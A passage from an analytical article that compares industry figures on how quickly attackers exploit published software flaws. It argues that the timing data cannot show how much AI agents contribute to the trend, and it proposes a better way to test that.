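| VulnCheck | Median time from CVE publication to evidence of exploitation | 120 days (2025) | 80 days (first half of 2026) |

The values differ partly because the companies count from different events and study different flaws. The metrics in Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) come from the company's own investigations of targeted attacks, where unknown flaws are probably more common than in attacks on whichever websites are vulnerable.

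A mean can also misrepresent the typical flaw. If attackers exploit two flaws 155 days before the patch and eight flaws 30 days after it, the mean is −7 days, yet an owner who installed each patch within a month would have been safe from eight of the ten. Mandiant's mean of −7 days alone therefore doesn't show how often attackers exploit flaws a week before the patch, though Czarniak takes it to mean that they "often" do.

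The starting values may also be unreliable. *Zero Day Clock* (Jericho, 2026) criticises a different project's series for starting in 2018, when almost nobody kept records of exploited flaws. The same problem could affect Flashpoint's figure of 745 days. If few people were looking for exploitation in 2018, they may have noticed it long after it began, which would exaggerate the later fall.

Recent figures don't all show faster exploitation. VulnCheck found that attackers exploited roughly 200 flaws within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, about the same as its figures of 196 for 2024 and 194 for 2025. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) reports that the share with evidence of exploitation by publication day rose from 23.6% in 2024 to 28.96% in 2025. The share then fell to 23.43%. But Rapid7 (2026), another security company, counted 146 newly disclosed high- or critical-severity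 flaws that attackers exploited in 2025, up from 71 in 2024. The two companies cover different periods and flaws, so both could be right.

In the first half of 2026, the first evidence of exploitation for 75 flaws in VulnCheck's data dates from 1 to 31 days after their CVE records were published. The figure for all of 2025 was only 80, according to a breakdown in the same report that adds up to VulnCheck's total of 884 flaws for that year. Attackers may be getting faster at turning advisories into exploits, the task where the invented example had the greatest uplift. But the change could also come from faster record-keeping. If the CVE record for a flaw already under attack comes out a few days earlier, the first evidence of exploitation may fall after publication instead of before it.

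### Why timing can't show AI's share

Most of the fall in Mandiant and Google's mean came before AI agents could do much hacking. The mean fell by 70 days between 2018 and 2025, and 64 days of that fall had happened by 2024. As Murray and colleagues note, GPT-4o solved only 12.5% of the Cybench competition tasks in May 2024. Other causes must account for much of the trend, such as more attackers looking for unknown flaws, slower patches or better detection of early attacks. AI could have contributed to the most recent fall, but we can't tell from the average whether it did.

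Kutscher writes that Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year when breaches "were the direct result of AI". Most of the examples in the article concern what happens after a break-in. For instance, one password-stealing program looked for AI tools already installed on the victim's computer and used them to search for files. Murray and colleagues point to reports from 2025, including one by Anthropic, that AI had given attackers meaningful help. Such reports show that attackers use AI, but they don't show how many of the attacks would have failed without it.

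VulnCheck also has evidence that attackers exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws that people had found with the help of AI. That is 1.3%, close to the rate for all flaws, which is mild evidence that AI-discovered flaws are no more dangerous than others once they are public. The rate is a poor measure of attackers' own use of AI, because the list contains flaws whose finders disclosed them and credited AI, and a criminal who finds a flaw with AI is unlikely to do either.

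The number of public exploits also doesn't show how much internet access helps an attacker. VulnCheck tracked more than 14,400 exploits for CVEs from 2025 and linked much of the growth to AI-generated code, some of which doesn't work or is misleading. The number of working exploits may therefore have grown by less than the total, and both attackers and AI agents with internet access have to sort through the bad ones.

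The target's records rarely help distinguish an agent from a person, because their requests can look the same. AI companies can see some misuse of their own services, but they often can't tell whether the attack worked. They also can't see what attackers do with models running on the attackers' own computers.

A better test would compare flaws that agents exploit well with flaws they struggle to exploit. If AI is speeding up exploitation, the time from advisory to first attack should fall more for the flaws agents exploit well. Researchers could sort new flaws into the two groups by agents' offline scores on them. They would still have to allow for human attackers, who may find the same flaws easy.
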